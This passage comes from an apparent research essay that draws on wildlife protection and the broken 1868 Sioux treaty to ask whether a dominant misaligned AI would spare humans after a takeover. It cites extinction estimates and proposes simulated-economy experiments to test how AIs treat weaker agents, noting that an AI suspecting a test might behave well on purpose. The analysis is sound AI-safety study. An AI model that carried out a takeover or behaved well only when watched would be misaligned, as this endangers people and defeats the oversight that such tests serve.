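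Estimates by Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, suggest that the risk of human extinction would be concentrated soon after an AI takeover. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, humans would have a 25% chance of going extinct within 300 years. The rate h estimated from US species gives about 17% over the same period, but the similarity is a coincidence. He attributes about 15 of the 25 percentage points to industrial expansion and most of the rest to the takeover itself or to AIs that actively want people dead. Anyone who survived the takeover and the expansion might face a very low yearly risk.

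### People who had a treaty

Unlike porpoises, humans can ask for their lives, offer a trade or fight. In many historical cases, a stronger group made promises to people who could do these things. The case of the Black Hills of South Dakota is among the best documented, because the U.S. Supreme Court set out its history at length in 1980.

The Sioux fought a war, led by the chief Red Cloud, that won them the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868. In it, the United States set aside a reservation that included the Black Hills for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". No later treaty could take any of the land unless three-quarters of adult Sioux men signed it. On paper, this protection was harder to undo than most wildlife laws.

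The cost of keeping the promise jumped in 1874, when an army expedition under George Custer confirmed that there was gold in the Black Hills. At first the army kept prospectors out, occasionally by force. The government offered the Sioux $6 million for the land, but their leaders knew about the gold and wanted at least $70 million. In November 1875 President Ulysses Grant secretly decided that soldiers would stop resisting the miners.

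The army then attacked Sioux who had stayed out on their treaty hunting grounds that winter. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but those who later surrendered lost their horses and weapons and depended on government food. In August, Congress cut off funding for this food until the Sioux gave up the Black Hills. Commissioners arrived with an agreement already written, and about 10% of the adult men signed it. Congress made it law in February 1877, less than nine years after the treaty.

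The Sioux could not sue over this until Congress allowed it in 1920, and a court dismissed their claim in 1942. The U.S. Supreme Court later upheld an award of $17.1 million, the land's value in 1877, plus a century of interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. In an introduction to Blackmun's opinion in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, the scholar Jace Weaver puts the unclaimed sum at more than $2 billion. In June 2026, all nine tribal nations in South Dakota voted to develop a bill that would return federal land in the Black Hills (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*).

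The Sioux treaty is a cleaner test of rising economic costs than most wildlife cases, because the land became valuable for a new reason and the promise failed within three years. But it is a single, famous case, so it can't show how often such treaties fail. The Sioux survived as a people and eventually won a judgment in court. That took a century, and it required a Congress willing to let them sue and judges who could rule against the government. People under a dominant AI might have no comparable legislature or courts.

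The ability to fight won the Sioux their treaty in 1868, but it also gave the government a reason to disarm them in 1876. The snail darter posed no threat to the government and never faced military force. Humans would probably be in the most danger while they could still threaten an AI but could no longer deter it.

American courts now enforce treaties more strictly, but Congress can still override them. Courts have blocked a land swap that would let Simplot expand its phosphate waste storage near Pocatello, Idaho, because the Shoshone-Bannock Tribes have treaty rights to the land. Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho’s Shoshone-Bannock Tribes push back against BLM, Simplot land swap* (2026) reports that the swap is now in the military budget bill. Congress weakened many wildlife protections in a similar way, through bills it could hardly refuse to pass.

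### One guardian or many

Wildlife protections result from a contest among agencies, companies, courts and voters. A single dominant AI would face no such contest unless it chose to set one up, and the lack of one could help or harm humans.

An AI's dominance could help humanity because some species and habitat protections failed when a small group gained and everybody else bore the costs. The Tellico Dam is the clearest example. An agent that bore all the costs itself would have had no economic reason to finish the dam, so even slight care for the fish would have been enough to save the river.

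The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge has stayed free of drilling partly because power changed hands before anyone could drill. Under a single dominant AI, there might be no later election to change who holds power, and nobody could appeal the AI's decisions.

With several AIs, human survival depends heavily on whether it is easier to protect Earth or to ruin it. Suppose there are ten AIs, and each has an independent 90% chance of wanting to spare humans. If any one of them could ruin Earth against the wishes of the others, humans would survive only if all ten wanted to spare them, and the chance of that is about 35% (0.9^10). If any one of them could protect Earth from the others, survival would be almost certain. Real AIs would probably not be independent, because developers train them on similar data by similar methods. The more alike they are, the closer both probabilities get to 90%.

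### What would survive

People protect nature partly for their own benefit. New Yorkers wanted forests to keep their rivers flowing, and hunters want deer. Some people hope that an AI would likewise keep humans because it found them useful or interesting.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another part of their book's online supplement. They imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it insisted on humans, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources. They make the same objection to Musk's plan for an AI that values truth and curiosity, since free and happy people are not the most efficient source of either.

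Chickens are in no danger of extinction, because people want eggs and meat. But many farms keep them in terrible conditions, and breeders have produced some with breasts so heavy that they can't walk. Pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about the animals themselves.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a more hopeful view of the same facts. It argues that an advanced AI would have no reason to farm humans because it would have no use for them. This is plausible, but the AI would also have no reason to provide for humans unless it cared about them.

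#### Survival on the terms that people give wildlife

The Endangered Species Act protects species but lets officials authorize the deaths of individual animals. An AI that protected humanity in the same way would only have to keep a population large enough to last. Conservation biologists once proposed 500 breeding adults as a rough minimum for long-term genetic health. A population of 10,000 people would be well above that minimum, but it would include only about one in 800,000 of the people now alive.

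If a dominant AI protected humanity the way people protect endangered species, the survivors would have no right to stay where they were or choose their own partners. Wildlife managers move animals, breed them in captivity and sometimes cull them. The protection would also be subject to exemptions, which American officials have granted even for a whale species with 51 members left.

Greenblatt ranks several kinds of human survival by how much of the AI's resources each would take. Preserving Earth's environment would take the most, followed by keeping people alive in shelters. Uploads, meaning computer simulations of scanned human brains, might take only about a trillionth of the AI's resources. He counts an upload as a death unless the person would accept it on reflection. An AI that cared very little about people might choose the option that takes the fewest resources.

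The discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises an option that would take even fewer resources. A superintelligence unwilling to spend much on humanity could let everyone die and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and internet archives. Seed banks provide similar insurance for plants. Rebuilding might preserve the human species, but it would do nothing for anyone alive today.

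People could expect much more from an AI that cared about what individuals want, although Yudkowsky and Soares think such care could also go wrong in many ways. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* includes some examples, meant as illustrations rather than predictions. One AI grants every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. Another holds people to the moral standards of the 2020s forever. A third counts nearly all life forms as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. An AI that asked people what they thought of its plans, as Christiano expects a kind agent to do, would avoid at least some of these outcomes.

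### What evidence from AI systems could add

The record of species protection can't show what an AI would care about. Experiments on AI systems might, and testing the three views would take different experiments.

Christiano's view is more plausible because sparing humanity would require less sacrifice from an AI over time, and because Americans already spend more than a millionth of their income on endangered species. It is somewhat weakened because the sacrifice is greatest early on, and because officials let the dusky seaside sparrow die out by failing to take cheap measures. Researchers could test the view by putting an AI in charge of a simulated economy that contained weaker agents with no power to reward or punish it. They could then increase the share of its score that the AI had to give up to spare those agents, from a millionth to 1% and then to half. If the AI harmed them to gain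 a millionth, that would be strong evidence against Christiano. An AI that spared them at a millionth but not at 1% would resemble the human record. The simulation should also include long, busy tasks in which sparing the weaker agents depended on remembering a small chore.

The evidence that people conserve selectively supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case, as does the lack of any appeal against a single guardian. Neither supports near-certainty that people would die, and the price arithmetic weakens their case if an AI cares about humans even slightly. Researchers could test whether AIs leave weaker agents as they are or try to improve them. But *If Anyone Builds It* argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, and that good behavior in training is fairly weak evidence of what it would do with many more options. This seriously limits such tests, and would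 make bad behavior in a simulation more informative than good behavior, especially if the AI suspected a test. Researchers could learn more by repeating the experiment on successive models to see whether any care for weaker agents shrinks as the models' abilities and options grow.

The wildlife record partly supports Hanson, Salib and Goldstein, because organized defenders with legal rights often achieved more than widespread public affection did. The Black Hills case counts against them. The Sioux had a signed treaty, but it failed once the United States wanted the land and controlled the army, the courts and the food. The most useful test of their view would let an AI make a profitable agreement with a weaker partner and then remove the partner's power to punish a breach. It should also include other AIs that could enforce the agreement at a small loss to themselves, since humans under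 a dominant AI would have to rely on others for enforcement.
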